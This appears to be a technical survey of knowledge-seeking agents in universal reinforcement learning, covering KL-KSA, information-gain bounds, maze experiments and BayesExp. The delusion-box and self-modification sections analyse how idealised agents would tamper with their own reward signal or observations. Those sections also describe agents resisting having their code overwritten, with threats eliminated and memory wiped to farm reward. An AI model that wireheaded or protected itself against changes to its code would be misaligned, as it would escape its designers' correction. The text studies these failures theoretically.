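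The expected gain from each toss of the bent coin shrinks quickly. The third toss yields 0.120 bits on average, and the expected total over any number of tosses can't exceed 1 bit, the entropy of the agent's initial beliefs about the coin. The actual total can exceed that limit. If the coin lands heads and then tails, the agent gains 0.531 bits and then 0.737 bits, even though it finishes exactly as unsure as it started, because the KL measure counts both changes in belief. The agent can't plan to exploit this, since its expected total still obeys the limit.

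Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information. This holds only once the agent knows that it is looking at noise. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 1/2 to a coin being fair and spreads the other 1/2 evenly over 1,024 machines, each of which repeats its own pattern of ten tosses forever. The agent expects to gain half a bit from the first toss and 5 bits from the first ten, all of them about which pattern is repeating, if any is. The eleventh toss is the first to give evidence of whether there is a pattern, and the agent expects to gain 0.311 bits from it.

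An agent whose model class contains all computable environments has far more patterns to rule out, so it would presumably watch the detuned television for quite a while before losing interest. Aslanides calls knowledge an objective quantity, up to the choice of model class and prior, and these choices matter a great deal.

### A finite amount to learn

The 1-bit limit for the bent coin is a case of a general rule that the agent's expected information gains over its whole life add up to at most Ent(w), the entropy of its initial beliefs. This is because an information gain equals, on average, a drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs, which can't fall below zero. For the patterned coin the limit is 6 bits, of which 5 come from the first ten tosses and 1 from finding out whether the coin is fair. For the two levers, with the weights given earlier, it is about 2.48 bits. An agent that turns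 out to live in ν₅₀₀₀, where the doubtful lever starts giving reward at step 5000, gains 25.6 bits, about ten times what it expected, because it considered that world so unlikely.

With the simplicity prior, w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), the entropy is infinite, and the lever worlds alone are enough to make it so. A program can specify a starting step with j binary digits in roughly j + 2·log₂ j bits, by giving the digits and their number. Each such world then has a weight of around 2^(−j)/j². There are about 2^j of them, so their total weight is around 1/j². Each has a surprise of at least about j bits, so the group adds around j × 1/j² = 1/j to the entropy. The sum over all lengths, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, is infinite.

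This causes trouble for KL-KSA. If the agent counted all future steps equally, several of its plans might each have an infinite expected gain, and it would have no way to rank them. Discounting prevents that, but the simplest argument that the agent eventually learns its world still uses up a finite supply of information. The remedy is to penalize long programs slightly more:

w(ν) = 2^(−(1+ε)·K(ν)), for some small ε > 0, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1

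Before the rescaling, each environment contributes (1+ε)·K(ν)·2^(−(1+ε)·K(ν)) to the entropy, which is the old weight 2^(−K(ν)) times (1+ε)·K(ν)·2^(−ε·K(ν)). The second factor can't exceed (1+ε) × 0.53/ε, because the exponential eventually shrinks faster than K(ν) grows. The old weights add up to at most 1, so with ε = 0.1 the total is below 5.9 bits. Rescaling keeps it finite.

The change gives complicated worlds less weight. For example, a lever that starts paying at a time step whose number has a hundred patternless digits takes a program of roughly 330 bits. With ε = 0.1, the change divides that world's weight by a further 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, ignoring the rescaling. A smaller ε reduces the weight less, but it raises the bound on the entropy in proportion to 1/ε. The theory does not single out a particular value of ε.

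### Predicting the consequences of actions not taken

Orseau and colleagues' main result is that KL-KSA's predictions eventually become accurate for every action, including those it never tries. But AIXI's predictions can stay wrong forever for an action it has stopped taking.

The reasoning can run as follows for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, a prior of finite entropy and a class that contains μ. Let Vₜ be the value of its best plan at step t, with the present step counted at full weight, the next at 0.9, the one after at 0.81, and so on. Now add up Vₜ over the agent's whole life. The gain at step 50 counts fully in V₅₀, at 0.9 in V₄₉ and at 0.81 in V₄₈, so altogether it counts at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times. Since all the expected gains together come to at most Ent(w),

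E[V₀ + V₁ + V₂ + …] ≤ 10 · Ent(w)

Every Vₜ is non-negative, and an infinite series of non-negative numbers can have a finite sum only if its terms approach zero. The value of the best plan therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

This holds for observations that the mixture generates, but the agent's observations come from the true world μ. The mixture gives every history at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it, so any event with probability zero under the mixture also has probability zero under μ. Vₜ therefore goes to zero under μ as well.

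If the best plan has almost no value, neither does any other plan. By the identity above, the expected gain of a plan is at least w(μ | h) · KL(μ, ξ), where the divergence now compares what μ and the mixture predict for the plan's observations. For a plan of any fixed length, discounting shrinks this bound by at most a fixed factor. So either the divergence or the weight on the true environment μ goes to zero.

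The weight on the true environment μ almost certainly doesn't fall to zero. For it to fall to a thousandth of its initial value, the history must be a thousand times more probable under the mixture than under μ, and the chance that this ever happens in μ is at most 1 in 1,000. So the mixture's predictions for every plan of that length must converge to the true probabilities, whether or not the agent carries the plan out.

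A reward-seeking agent can assign a low value to an action whose outcome is uncertain because it expects little reward. KL-KSA can neglect an action in the long run only if it can already predict roughly what would happen.

The theorem does not imply that the agent identifies its environment. Aslanides gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. If they are still green on Wednesday, the same hypothesis with a later date remains possible, and no experiment can rule out every date. The agent predicts correctly over any fixed number of steps but may still give some weight to environments that differ from the true one in the distant future.

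The theorem also doesn't guarantee fast learning. The argument implies that, in the true world, the expected number of steps at which the best plan is worth more than δ bits is at most 10 · Ent(w)/(δ · w(μ)). For ν₅₀₀₀ and δ = 0.01, this allows about 120 billion such steps, although the agent has nothing left to learn after step 5000. For a world whose shortest program has a few hundred bits, the bound exceeds the number of atoms on Earth. Aslanides states a corresponding theorem that KL-KSA is asymptotically optimal in general environments with respect to its own utility, not reward.

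### Does KL-KSA avoid traps?

Orseau and colleagues also write that KL-KSA "avoids taking actions leading to inescapable traps". This makes sense because a trapped agent can't run experiments outside the trap, and KL-KSA accounts for that lost information when it plans. For example, if the agent already knows everything about a pit, jumping in would give it zero bits of information from then on, so it stays out as long as anything remains to learn elsewhere.

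The claim is less secure if the trap contains something interesting. The following example is invented for the purpose. A sealed room has one door, which opens only from the outside. Its contents would give the agent 1 bit at the moment it enters and nothing afterwards. The world outside currently gives r bits per step, and this rate never rises. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent compares

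entering now: 1

learning outside for one more step, then entering: r + 0.9 × 1

The agent stays outside while r, the information it gains there per step, is more than 0.1 bits, and enters once r falls below that. Suppose that r has just fallen below 0.1 and will shrink by 1% per step from then on. The agent could still gain about 10 bits outside, but so slowly that their discounted value is only about 0.92 bits. It therefore gives them up for the 1 bit it gets by entering.

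The theorem implies that, with probability 1, KL-KSA eventually enters the room or loses access to it in some other way. While the agent can still enter the room, entering is worth 1 bit, so its best plan is worth at least 1 bit. But by the theorem, the value of the best plan goes to zero with probability 1. Once inside, the agent satisfies the theorem trivially, because the theorem concerns only the plans still open to it, and there is nothing left to predict in the room.

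Changing the discounting doesn't remove the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is 0.01 bits per step, so the agent enters later. An agent that counts every step equally up to a last step m would enter at step m, when it has the least to lose. With no discounting and no last step, entering one step later is always better as long as there is anything left to learn outside, so there is no best plan. The same difficulty arises in Wyeth and Hutter's example of a button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t.

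So far the agent has known that the door locks behind it. Uncertainty about this makes the door more attractive. Suppose the room is empty and, with probability 1/2, the agent can walk straight back out. Trying the door now gives 1 bit, because it settles whether the room is a trap. If the outside rate stays constant at r, never entering is worth 10r, and entering is worth 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 10r = 1 + 4.5r. The agent therefore enters whenever r is below about 0.18. Just below this threshold, it accepts an even chance of being trapped permanently in an empty room, but would refuse to enter a room that was certain to trap it, even if that room contained a full bit.

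The trap claim seems to mean that KL-KSA avoids a known trap as long as it expects to gain more discounted information outside the trap than inside. An agent that doesn't plan ahead would do worse, because it would enter the trap for the first bit of information available there. But KL-KSA is not averse to irreversible actions in general. Cohen, Catt and Hutter later proved a much broader result about what happens to agents that explore everything.

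### Tests in a small maze

KL-KSA behaved as Orseau and colleagues expected in their various toy experiments. A larger set of tests used AIXIjs, software that Aslanides wrote for his thesis at the Australian National University with help from an undergraduate, Sean Lamont. It has about 6,000 lines of JavaScript and runs in a web browser. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter used it for the experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*.

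The standard test world is a maze of 10 × 10 tiles. Each tile is empty, a wall or a dispenser, and the standard maze has one dispenser. At each step the agent moves in one of four directions or stands still, and it sees only whether each of the four neighbouring tiles is a wall. It gets a reward of −1 on an empty tile, −10 for bumping into a wall, and 100 with probability 0.75 on the dispenser. The dispenser looks like an empty tile, so the agent can identify it only by the reward.

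No computer can consider every possible environment, and even listing all mazes is impractical. With two types of tile, a 6 × 6 grid has 2³⁶ possible layouts, or about 70 billion. The tests therefore used two much smaller sets of beliefs. In the location model, the agent knows the maze and the probability that the dispenser gives a reward, but not which of the 100 tiles holds the dispenser, so it can learn at most about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100). In the tile-by-tile model (the Dirichlet model, after the probability distribution it uses), the agent has separate beliefs about every tile, so it must also learn the layout, the number of dispensers and how often each gives a reward.

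To choose an action, the software uses a planning method called ρUCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates 600 possible futures, each six steps long, using the agent's own beliefs to generate the observations. Within these simulations, it favours actions that have done well so far, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried:

score of action a = (average simulated value of a)/(m·(β − α)) + C·√(log T/T(a))

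Here m is the planning horizon of six steps, α and β are the lowest and highest possible utility per step, T is the number of simulations that have reached this node of the tree so far, T(a) is the number of those that tried action a, and C is a constant, usually √2. After the last simulation, the agent takes the action with the highest average value.

The agents in these tests are much more short-sighted than the ones in the theorems. With the discount factor of 0.99, the effective horizon at a tolerance of 1% is 459 steps, but the planner looked only six steps ahead.

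The formula also puts Shannon-KSA at a disadvantage. Square-KSA's utility lies between −1 and 0, and KL-KSA's lies between 0 and the prior's entropy if the prior is uniform. Shannon-KSA's utility, surprise, has no upper limit, so Aslanides had to choose one, β, which he set to 1,000 bits. The formula's first term is then only 6/6000 = 0.001 for a plan that yields 1 bit of surprise at each of its six steps, while the bonus is about 0.33 for an action that has had a fifth of the 600 simulations. As a result, the planner spreads its simulations almost evenly over good and bad continuations, and Aslanides suspects that this explains some of Shannon-KSA's poor behaviour.

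To halve the computation, the software also changes KL-KSA's utility from the drop in entropy to minus the entropy of the new beliefs. Aslanides argues that this doesn't affect the agent's choices, because the entropy of its present beliefs is the same whatever it does next. That is right for a single step. But if the planner adds up this utility over six steps, a bit learned at the first step lowers the entropy at all six, while a bit learned at the last step lowers it only once, so the implemented agent also prefers to learn early.

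One experiment added a noisy tile that produces random observations. It draws them from a set so large that each is less probable than anything the agents could expect to see by exploring. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA got "hooked on noise" and stopped exploring, and their exploration curves practically coincide. KL-KSA explored normally. Since Square-KSA also failed, even though it has no problem with its utility bounds, the failure seems to come from seeking surprise and not from the planner.

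The ordinary maze also has a source of noise, the dispenser. Each step on it has an entropy of 0.81 bits, even for an agent that knows its payout probability exactly. Under the location model, an agent that has received one reward knows where the dispenser is and has nothing left to learn. Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA stay there because the dispenser is now the only unpredictable part of the environment. KL-KSA assigns every action a value of zero, so it chooses among them at random and wanders off. Averaged over 50 runs, it explored slightly more of the maze than the other two, but since it was moving at random, this is little evidence of curiosity.

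Aslanides reports that, under the location model, the Square and Shannon agents collected significantly more reward than the reward-seeking Bayesian agent, and that he had no good hypothesis for why. Their attraction to the dispenser's randomness explains why they collect any reward, but not why they collect more than an agent that seeks it.

The agents differed more clearly under the tile-by-tile model. All three explored more than under the location model because there was more to learn, and KL-KSA explored considerably more than the other two. In one run, KL-KSA had come across the dispenser by step 36, was still ignoring it and exploring elsewhere at step 172, and had discovered more than 90% of the maze by step 440. The reward-seeking agent effectively stopped exploring at around step 150 under either model. The worlds were small and the models already had the right general form, so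 these results illustrate the theory more than they test it.

After visiting the whole maze, KL-KSA continues to gain information by revisiting tiles. The tile-by-tile model starts with a uniform prior over the probability that a tile gives a reward. Under this prior, the agent expects the first visit to a tile to yield about 0.28 bits, and after n visits it expects somewhat less than 1/n bits from the next one. These gains shrink towards zero but never reach it, and their sum has no limit because measuring a probability to unlimited precision takes unlimited information.

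## The delusion box: can a knowledge-seeking agent deceive itself?

The agents in the mazes and coin tosses could not tamper with what they saw, but a real robot could paint over its camera or rewire the cable that carries its reward signal. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) asked what four kinds of ideal agent would do with this power. They argued that only the knowledge-seeker would keep observing the real world.

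### Four agents and a box

Ring and Orseau split the environment into two parts. The inner environment is the world proper, and the delusion box sits between it and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the inner environment and a program, d, to the box. The box runs d on whatever the inner environment produces:

what the agent observes = d(what the inner environment produced)

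At first d changes nothing. The inner environment can't read d, so tampering with d doesn't affect it. The agent doesn't know in advance that there is a box, but it has explored enough to believe in one as strongly as the argument requires. Let P be the strength of that belief.

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. On a scale from 0 to 1, this plan is worth at least P. If the agent never tampers, it gets an average reward of r̄ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one, so honesty is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P). Tampering is therefore better as soon as

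P > 1/(2 − r̄)

For an agent that gets its reward from the steady lever, with r̄ = 1/2, the threshold is 2/3. If the agent could get a reward of 0.9 without deceiving itself, the threshold would rise only to about 0.91. The agent needs to falsify only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged, so it still observes the world.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations first satisfy some goal, and every step of delay halves the value. Suppose the goal is to see the view from a summit ten steps away. The climb is then worth 2⁻¹⁰. If the agent assigns probability P to the existence of a box that would display the view after one step, trying the box is worth P/2, so the agent chooses the box over the climb once P exceeds 1/512. The box replaces the agent's real observations, so the agent can no longer see its environment.

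The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 for every observation it predicts correctly. If there are two possible observations at each step, a wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining weight, so the agent makes at most log₂(1/w) errors in a world of prior weight w. Suppose the true world has a prior weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and all worlds with a box have a combined weight of 1/16. The agent could then make 100 errors before it learns the true world, but only about four before it is convinced that there is a box. Once convinced, it can program the box to show only zeros and predict every later observation correctly.

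The knowledge-seeking agent, here a version of Square-KSA that scores its whole history a fixed number of steps ahead, has the opposite incentive. Every world with a box predicts zeros when the box is set to show zeros, so seeing them rules out none of those worlds. The agent can learn at most from them that there is a box, which is worth about 4 bits in this example, while the inner world could yield 100. Ring and Orseau conclude that the agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". It may still try the box occasionally while it is unsure how the box works, since it can learn from the result.

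Ring and Orseau offer these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as full theorems. The last one concerns an agent that already knows which observations its actions will produce, though it scores them by the mixture. They expect, but do not show, that an agent that has to learn its world would behave similarly.

### Why knowledge is hard to fake

Orseau gave the intuition in his interview with MIRI. An agent can easily put rewards into its environment, but it can't put new knowledge there, because it already knows what it would be adding.

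For any plan that uses the box with some program d, there is a second plan that takes the same actions in the inner environment but leaves the box alone, with the agent applying d to the observations itself. The second agent knows everything the first one does, and may know more, because d can merge two observations but never split one. At step 0, for example, the doubtful lever is worth 0.81 bits. A box that swaps "payment" and "no payment" leaves this at 0.81, and a box that always shows a payment reduces it to zero. Merging outcomes can't raise the entropy or lower the sum of squares, so neither the Shannon agent nor the Square agent can gain from the box. This assumes that the agent knows d, can calculate it, and has no source of randomness to put into it.

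Seeking knowledge is different from seeking good predictions. Orseau warned MIRI that an agent built to predict its future well might jump into a trap where it sees the same thing whatever it does. In an empty sealed room, for example, its predictions would be right at every step. A knowledge-seeking agent would predict just as well there, but it scores only when its beliefs change, so it gains nothing from the room.

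Orseau added that knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility that an agent can't fake, though he was "not 100% sure". That claim seems too strong. Ring and Orseau let the goal-seeking agent's utility depend on observations alone, whereas the knowledge-seeker's utility depends on the whole history, including the programs it sent to the box. An agent whose goal also depended on those programs could ignore a faked view.

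In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard proposes defining utility over the agent's model of the world as a general remedy of this kind. An agent that wants to reach a summit then gains no utility from a picture of the view if its model still places it in the valley. The remedy requires an accurate model, and Hibbard notes that an inaccurate one can cause worse problems than self-delusion, as when a person mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The designer must also specify the goal in terms of the model, which is unnecessary for a knowledge-seeking agent.

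### A box with noise in it

The argument fails for Shannon-KSA when there is randomness. Orseau acknowledged to MIRI that his 2011 agent can get addicted to noise, and that this could well be called self-delusion.

A delusion box makes the addiction to noise worse. Ring and Orseau's box runs a deterministic program, but a real device could contain a physical source of noise. Suppose the agent sees only a picture of 16 dots, like the one on the detuned television, and sets the box to replace every picture with a uniformly random one. A random picture has the highest entropy possible for an observation of this size, so no experiment in the inner world could be worth more to Shannon-KSA, and very few could match it. Square-KSA has the same preference because a uniform distribution also minimizes the sum of squares. An agent watching a detuned television can still look elsewhere, but these agents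 would choose to have the box replace everything they see with noise and would never turn it off.

KL-KSA wouldn't deceive itself with noise once it is sure that the source is random, because mixing noise into its observations can't increase the expected information gain and will usually reduce it.

A cleverer way to cheat would be to manufacture things to learn. Suppose the agent fully understands a machine that mints bent coins, choosing at random whether each one lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The agent predicts the tosses of each new coin just as it predicted those of the bent coin in the previous section. But here KL-KSA assigns the tosses zero value, because every environment it considers possible contains the same machine and gives the same probabilities for every toss.

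So KL-KSA can't keep earning reward by minting coins and tossing them. Its curiosity is odd in this respect, because most people would say that the tosses reveal something about the coin, but KL-KSA is rewarded only for learning the laws of its world, not for learning facts that it attributes to chance.

The protection also depends on the prior the designer chooses. If the agent's model gave every coin its own unknown bias, as the tile-by-tile maze model does with the payout of every tile, the agent would expect to learn up to 1 bit from each new coin, and the machine would never run out of information to give. A prior with infinitely many such unknowns has infinite entropy, so the argument that the agent can gain only finite information no longer applies.

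### Agents that can't work everything out

Ring and Orseau give their agents unlimited computing power, on the grounds that only such agents can be guaranteed to find the best strategy. A real agent, with limited computing power, could know exactly which program it has put in the box and still not know what the program will output.

Suppose it programs the box to show the digits of π, starting from the trillionth. An agent with unlimited computation predicts every digit, so it learns nothing. A bounded agent that can't calculate the digits in time would give each possible digit a probability of 1/10. A bounded Shannon-KSA would therefore score log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, per digit, even though the digits aren't random. It would be learning true facts about arithmetic, not about the world behind the box. A bounded KL-KSA might escape if all its models treated the digits as noise, but if some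 models predicted patterns in them, it would have a reason to keep watching.

An agent's memory is another weak point, because it is physically part of the world and the world can change it. Orseau told MIRI that an agent would generally find such changes difficult to notice. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) drops the usual assumption that an agent remembers everything perfectly.

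An agent that could erase its own memory might learn the same thing twice. Suppose KL-KSA tosses the bent coin of unknown bias, sees heads and then wipes the result, which returns its beliefs to 50–50. If the agent applied the KL formula to both the toss and the wipe, it would score about 1.27 bits per cycle and could repeat the cycle forever.

Leike and Aslanides define information gain as the drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This removes the loophole, because forgetting the toss earns a negative reward that exactly cancels the reward for seeing it. Orseau's original utility is safe too, because it scores everything the agent remembers at a future step, and an agent that has forgotten an observation can rule out fewer environments. The KL version is riskier for an agent that can edit its memory, although it seemed the more natural measure of learning earlier.

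### Would it protect its own code?

An agent that can tamper with its senses can perhaps also tamper with its program. *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011), a companion to the delusion-box paper, considers the four kinds of agent when they can rewrite their own code and the environment can read that code but not change it. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into something that no longer pursues its utility.

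The companion paper introduces a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to the entry *Simpleton Gambit* on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the test offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way if it turns itself into a program that only ever takes one default action. A utility maximizer accepts. If it was mistaken about the offer, it ends up with very little reward and can't do anything about it.

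By its own definition, a knowledge-seeking agent should agree to become a simpleton, losing its ability to act and to understand what it sees, if the environment would then reveal more than the agent could find out by itself. Its utility depends on the history and not on who chose the actions, and a simpleton still receives observations. KL-KSA would require real information in return, while Shannon-KSA would accept noise.

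In the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. The code is stored in the inner environment, and an infinitely fast device outside that environment runs it. Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

The reward-seeking agent now behaves exactly like the survival agent, at least in a simple case where the only other program it could become is a simpleton that gets no reward. The box guarantees a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent's code is intact, so the agent only has to protect that code. It uses the box to falsify only its reward signal, so it can still watch for threats with its other observations. The goal-seeking agent would be blind while using the box, so it might first look for a safe place, which Ring and Orseau say it could secure by hiding,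 negotiating or eliminating threats. The prediction-seeking agent faces what they call a "cruel dilemma", because learning about dangers means making prediction errors.

Ring and Orseau argue that the knowledge-seeker does not turn into a survival agent. They show this for a stand-in that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. If the environment replaces the agent's code, the agent receives only predictable input, so it has to survive to be surprised. Survival isn't enough, though, because an intact agent may still find nothing surprising. The knowledge-seeker therefore values survival as a means to knowledge, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it "somewhat more timorous". They conclude that it may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence, mainly because it behaves as designed. That doesn't show that the design is good.

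How timorous it is should depend on how much it still has to learn. Suppose an experiment would yield b bits but has a probability p of destroying the agent's code, and that the agent expects to learn V more bits if it survives. Ignoring the delay, the experiment is worth b + (1 − p)·V and skipping it is worth V, so the agent goes ahead if

b > p·V

If V is 5 bits and the risk of destruction is 10%, the experiment has to yield more than 0.5 bits to be worth the risk. The reward-seeking agent with a box would never take such a risk, because its future is always worth the maximum. If the convergence theorem carries over to agents whose code is part of the environment, V goes to zero for KL-KSA as it learns its world. Once V has fallen to 0.05 bits, KL-KSA accepts the same risk for any gain above 0.005 bits.

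## BayesExp: reward seeking with bursts of exploration

KL-KSA eventually learns to predict the result of every action but ignores reward, while AIXI seeks reward but can stop learning too soon. An agent could follow KL-KSA first and then AIXI, but choosing when to switch is hard. Leike points out that the agent should wait until AIXI's policy is close to optimal in the true environment. It can't check this because it doesn't know the true environment. An agent that switched only once would also miss any later change, such as the doubtful lever starting to give reward.

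BayesExp alternates between seeking reward and exploring, and it decides when to explore by calculating how much information it expects it could still gain. It comes from Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, which sets aside limits on computing power and studies only how well an agent can learn. The name now covers two algorithms. The thesis version, which Leike restates, works in infinite classes of environments, such as the class of all computable environments, and its guarantee is asymptotic. Lattimore and Hutter published another version in 2014 for finite classes, which doesn't use information gain and has a guarantee that bounds the number of mistakes.

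### The rule

The designer chooses a sequence of thresholds, ε₀, ε₁, ε₂ and so on, which shrink towards zero. Let Hₜ be the effective horizon at step t for a tolerance of εₜ. At each decision, the agent does the following:

1. It calculates the largest expected information gain that any policy could achieve over the next Hₜ steps.
2. If this is more than εₜ bits, it follows that information-seeking policy for all Hₜ steps and then decides again.
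3. Otherwise it takes the action that maximizes expected reward under the mixture, as AIXI would, for one step, and then decides again.

The same number εₜ sets both the threshold and the length of the burst, so later bursts need less information to start but last longer. The agent does not weigh information against reward, so it will give up any amount of reward for Hₜ steps whenever it can gain more than εₜ bits.

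### The two levers again

Suppose BayesExp faces the steady lever and the doubtful lever, with the same prior as before, a discount factor of 0.9 and thresholds εₜ = 1/√(t+4). The most informative plan is always to pull the doubtful lever throughout the burst. The table shows the agent's decisions if that lever keeps failing.

| Step | Threshold | Length of a burst | Best achievable gain | Decision |
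|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 bits | 7 steps | 1.83 bits | explore, steps 0–6 |
| 7 | 0.302 bits | 12 steps | 0.579 bits | explore, steps 7–18 |
| 19 | 0.209 bits | 15 steps | 0.222 bits | explore, steps 19–33 |
| 34 | 0.162 bits | 18 steps | 0.116 bits | pull the steady lever |
| 49 | 0.1374 bits | 19 steps | 0.1379 bits | explore, steps 49–67 |
| 153 | 0.0798 bits | 24 steps | 0.0800 bits | explore, steps 153–176 |

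AIXI would also choose the steady lever at step 34, but it would never go back to the doubtful one. BayesExp goes back at step 49, when the available information exceeds the threshold. The threshold keeps falling, and the available information grows while the agent stays away because the doubtful lever has had more time to start giving reward.

Each failed burst makes a late start less likely, so the agent waits longer before the next one. After step 153, the next burst comes at around step 640, and the one after that comes just before step 5,000. By then the agent has spent 108 steps exploring, about 2% of its steps so far.

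If the true world is ν₁₀₀, where the lever starts paying at step 100, the agent's first pull, at step 153, reveals that it pays. The agent then has nothing left to learn, because future payments are the same in every world it still considers possible. But the rule commits it to the burst until step 176, and its information-seeking policy now has no preference between the levers, so it may pull the steady lever for the remaining 23 steps. From step 177 on, it pulls the lever that gives a reward of 1.

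### Why the average gap goes to zero

Leike and Hutter outline Lattimore's proof that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal. The proof shows that the agent acts almost optimally when it isn't exploring, and that the fraction of time it spends exploring tends to zero.

The agent exploits only if no plan for the next Hₜ steps has an expected gain above εₜ. As in the argument for KL-KSA, the expected gain of any plan is at least w(μ | h) · KL(μ, ξ). So for every plan

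KL(μ, ξ) ≤ εₜ/w(μ | h)

This bound falls to zero because the weight on the true environment stays bounded away from zero. The mixture's predictions therefore become accurate even for plans the agent has never carried out.

To turn accurate predictions into accurate values, the argument can use the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

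TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The total variation distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9 is 0.4. Total variation distance is at most √(KL · ln 2/2), where KL is the KL divergence in bits. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, the mixture's estimate of a policy's value differs from the true value by at most the distance between the mixture's and the true environment's predictions up to the horizon, plus εₜ for the rewards beyond it.

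Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the agent gives the true environment a weight of 1/2. The divergence is then at most 0.02 bits, the distance at most 0.083, and the error in any estimated value at most 0.093. The agent picks the policy with the highest estimate, so it loses at most twice that error, about 0.19. If the weight on the true environment were only 1/1000, the same threshold would guarantee nothing. In a complex world, BayesExp can therefore exploit confidently for a long time before the theorem gives a useful guarantee.

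The rarity of bursts follows from the finite supply of information. This requires a prior with finite entropy, such as the simplicity prior with its slightly larger penalty on long programs. Add up the gains that the agent expects from its bursts, each estimated when the burst starts. The sum S is finite with probability 1, because its own expected value can't exceed the entropy of the prior. Every burst that has started by step t contributed more than εₜ, so there have been fewer than S/εₜ of them. If the horizon never shrinks with age, none of them lasts more than Hₜ steps, so

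steps spent exploring by step t < S · Hₜ/εₜ

If Hₜ/εₜ grows more slowly than t, the share of time spent exploring goes to zero. For the thresholds in the lever example, Hₜ/εₜ is about 6.6% of t at step one million and 0.9% at step 100 million. The steps just before a burst also have a low value, because the agent is about to give up reward, but they add only about one horizon of low-value steps per burst. A full proof must also cover bursts that are likely but not certain. The average gap then goes to zero, as weak optimality requires.

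### What the discounting has to look like

Leike's conditions are that the horizon Hₜ grows monotonically with t and that the thresholds εₜ make Hₜ/εₜ grow more slowly than t. Suitable thresholds exist whenever, for every fixed tolerance, the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Geometric discounting meets this requirement because its effective horizon doesn't grow.

Under power discounting, the effective horizon doesn't grow more slowly than t. If the reward at step t has weight 1/t², the horizon for a tolerance of 10% is about 9t. A burst of exploration that starts at step 1,000 lasts until about step 10,000, by which time the agent has spent at least 90% of its steps exploring. BayesExp would have to do this repeatedly, so the average gap between its value and the optimal value can't converge to zero. More generally, Lattimore proved that if the horizon for some tolerance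 doesn't grow more slowly than t, no deterministic policy is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments.

That theorem does not apply to randomized policies. Thompson sampling, for example, draws an environment at random from the agent's beliefs, then acts for an effective horizon as if that environment were the true one. Leike proves that the expected gap of Thompson sampling goes to zero in every environment of the class, with no condition on how the horizon grows.

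### Why whole bursts rule out the strong guarantee

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap itself to go to zero, and BayesExp's gap doesn't. Suppose the doubtful lever never pays. At the start of the burst at step 153, the agent is about to earn nothing for 24 steps, while the best policy would earn 1/2 at each of them. The gap is

½ · (1 − 0.9²⁴) ≈ 0.46

A burst covers all but a fraction εₜ of the remaining weight, so the gap at the start of later bursts approaches 1/2. The bursts become rare but never stop, because the threshold eventually falls below the information the agent still expects to gain from the lever.

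Shorter bursts would be enough in this world, since one pull shows whether the lever has started giving reward. But the agent needs the full burst if the exploring action leads into a corridor as long as the effective horizon, as in Leike's proof that Bayes-optimal agents explore too little. It then has to walk the whole corridor to find out whether a reward has appeared at the end.

Occasional random actions won't get the agent through the corridor. The usual example of this approach is an ε-greedy agent, which takes a random action with a small fixed probability. Suppose the corridor is 24 steps long, the agent acts randomly 10% of the time, and half of its random actions are the right ones. Its probability of completing the corridor on a given attempt would be about 0.05²⁴, or 6 in 10³². Aslanides lists avoiding "ugly heuristics such as ε-greedy" as an advantage of BayesExp.

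The agent therefore has to explore for long stretches, and a deterministic policy incurs the full loss at every step where it starts one. Inq, a later agent, achieves strong asymptotic optimality by starting its explorations at random.

### A version that limits the number of mistakes

A guarantee about the agent's behavior in the limit doesn't limit how many mistakes it makes along the way. In the lever world, no single limit on mistakes can hold for every starting step, because the agent must either keep testing the doubtful lever forever or risk permanently missing its reward.

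*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) therefore considers a finite class of K environments. Its agent, BayesExp, also alternates between bursts of exploration and exploitation, but it measures the value of exploring by total variation distance. The candidate policies are those that are optimal in some surviving environment, together with the Bayes-optimal policy. BayesExp finds the candidate policy and surviving environment for which the environment's predictions over the next d steps are furthest from the mixture's. If this distance is above a fixed threshold, the agent follows that policy for d steps. Otherwise, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

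Information gain is an average weighted by the agent's beliefs, so an unlikely environment contributes little to it. The 2014 algorithm reacts to the largest disagreement among the remaining environments, however unlikely they are, so it needs a rule for discarding environments. It keeps a counter for each environment, to which it repeatedly adds the squared distance between that environment's predictions and the mixture's. It deletes the environment when the counter exceeds log(4K/δ²), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The mixture soon learns to predict what the true environment μ predicts, so μ's counter stays within the limit forever with probability at least 1 − δ/2.

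Lattimore and Hutter considered using relative entropy (KL divergence) to measure how fast the mixture learns. They say that, somewhat surprisingly, this gives weaker results because relative entropy has no upper limit.

Their main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of steps at which the agent's value is more than ε below the best achievable value is at most

416 · K · d/(ε²(1 − γ)²) · log(4K/δ²)

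The symbols are:

- K, the number of environments in the class
- γ, the discount factor
- ε, the loss of value that counts as a mistake
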